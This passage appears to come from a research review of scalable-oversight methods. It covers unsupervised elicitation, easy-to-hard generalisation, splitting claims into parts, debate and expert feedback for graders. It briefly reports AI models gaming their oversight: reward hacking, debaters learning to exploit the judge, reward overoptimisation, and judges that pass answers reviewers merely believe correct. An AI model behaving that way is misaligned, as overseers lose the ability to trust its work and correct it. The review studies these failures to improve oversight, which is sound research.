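Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests for methods that train on easy labelled tasks or use no labels. In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which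 have no correct label, as about mathematics. The tests used Llama 3.1 models without written reasoning, so current models may do better.

Studies that vary only difficulty disagree about how well training transfers. Some earlier work found that training on easy problems was almost as good as training on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds only limited transfer from easy to hard problems, or from hard to easy, when models' results rather than people's opinions determine difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems usually helped with larger ones in the same form, but models had more trouble transferring a procedure to a different form.

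### Why success in checkable domains is not enough

Suppose one judge passes correct answers, and another passes answers that a careful reviewer would believe are correct. On tasks that reviewers can check reliably, these are the same answers, so the judges get identical scores. A developer who starts out thinking a new judge is equally likely to be either kind should still think so after 10,000 such tests. The judges differ only on tasks where reviewers make mistakes, and there the developer has no trusted labels to tell them apart.

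*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. A developer might want a system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, so the developer could train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill carries over. But checking whether it has carried over requires grading the designs, and so does correcting for the judge's error rates. Waiting for outcomes is slow for investments, and in safety research the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

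The argument shows only that a judge's success in other domains is not enough to certify it in an unchecked one, though it may still work there. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that further evidence could come from a theory of generalisation good enough to predict where skills carry over, or from better ways to grade the difficult task directly.

Exam results are evidence of the gap between checkable and open-ended work. With access to retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the Polish procurement examination that Karp and colleagues studied, but it failed the written part.

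*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained eight versions of one small Qwen model, changing only the questions and the source of the reward. All eight scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on a mathematics test, but their scores on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%. A developer could have learned almost nothing from the mathematics scores about which version wrote the best chat answers. However, an LLM judge graded the chat, so part of the range could reflect that judge's taste.

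### Stronger models know more domains

A capable enough judge may not be outside its domain in finance, law or medicine, because its training data already covers these fields widely. This is often true where experts can check. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed with human experts on 90 of 100 verdicts. But Gemini accepted eight of the 28 answers that the experts had marked incorrect.

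A model may also know more than the people supervising it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other instead of giving the model human labels. On a task where people were right only 60% of the time, the method drew out abilities that human labels did not.

The method found nothing useful when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. A professional standard, such as the one behind the psychologist's objection to a premature diagnosis, could be similarly hard to infer. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that a more noticeable feature can take the standard's place.

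### Splitting hard claims into parts

Another reply is that people can check parts of an answer, such as the profit figures in a company valuation, even when they cannot judge the whole. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such checks test necessary conditions, so a wrong profit figure is enough to reject a valuation, but correct figures do not prove that it is good. Suppose half of all valuations are good, every good one passes, and the checks catch 60% of the bad ones. About 71% of the valuations that pass are then good. If the model learns in training to avoid only the errors that the checks detect, and the checks then catch just 20% of bad valuations, the share of passing valuations that are good falls to 56%. The paper's method therefore trains models on failed checks and does not treat a pass as proof of quality.

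Some parts will still require judgment, such as whether a growth forecast is reasonable. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) finds that even when developers can write their criteria as a checklist, the main difficulty is still getting a useful reward from an imperfect checker.

Bowkis and colleagues add that the parts are hard to recombine when their errors are related. For example, ten findings might each be twice as likely if a valuation is sound as if it isn't. If the odds start even and the findings are independent, together they would make it 99.9% likely that the valuation is sound. If they all depend on the same sales forecast, they may be worth little more than one finding, which alone would make it 67% likely. Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this well, although splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

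### Debate

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose errors the judge would have missed. A judge who hears from only one adviser has no such protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more with the stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

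Debate has helped people judge claims more accurately in recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), it raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice did not improve it. Even after debate, people were wrong in over 40% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

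LLM judges benefited less consistently. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Larger panels of LLM judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree. Debate helped the weaker judge in three of five pairs of models, mainly by making it accept fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit.

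The tests covered only programming and logic problems, where a program can verify the answer. A developer needs trusted labels to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. In a domain where no one has checked the answers, the developer would have to assume that it is.

Training with debate is newer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. In another study, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

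### Expert rubrics and feedback

Rubrics written by experts can also help expose errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law examinations, cites a study in which three LLM judges had the full grading materials. Pooling their marks raised agreement with expert marks, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best single judge. *GPBam* also has its judges grade control answers, including the model solution to a different case. A judge that rewards only legal style would give this solution a high mark, so the control can expose the kind of error seen in the Polish examination.

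Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a little expert feedback can keep a weak grader accurate during training. Their models wrote short stories or plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model played the expert, and a copy of the model in training was the grader. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = improvement with the grader ÷ improvement when the expert grades everything.

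When the grader worked alone, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, as in other cases of reward overoptimisation. Stopping training before the scores fell still recovered only 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Rubrics based on the expert's comments raised the figure for stories to 35% but did not improve the plans.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written assessments worked much better. For stories, it closed about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and for plans it closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer. Graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust.

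This method saves expert time but still depends on an expert who can recognise good work. Ye and Benton's measure treats the expert's scores as correct, so it would not reveal the expert's mistakes.
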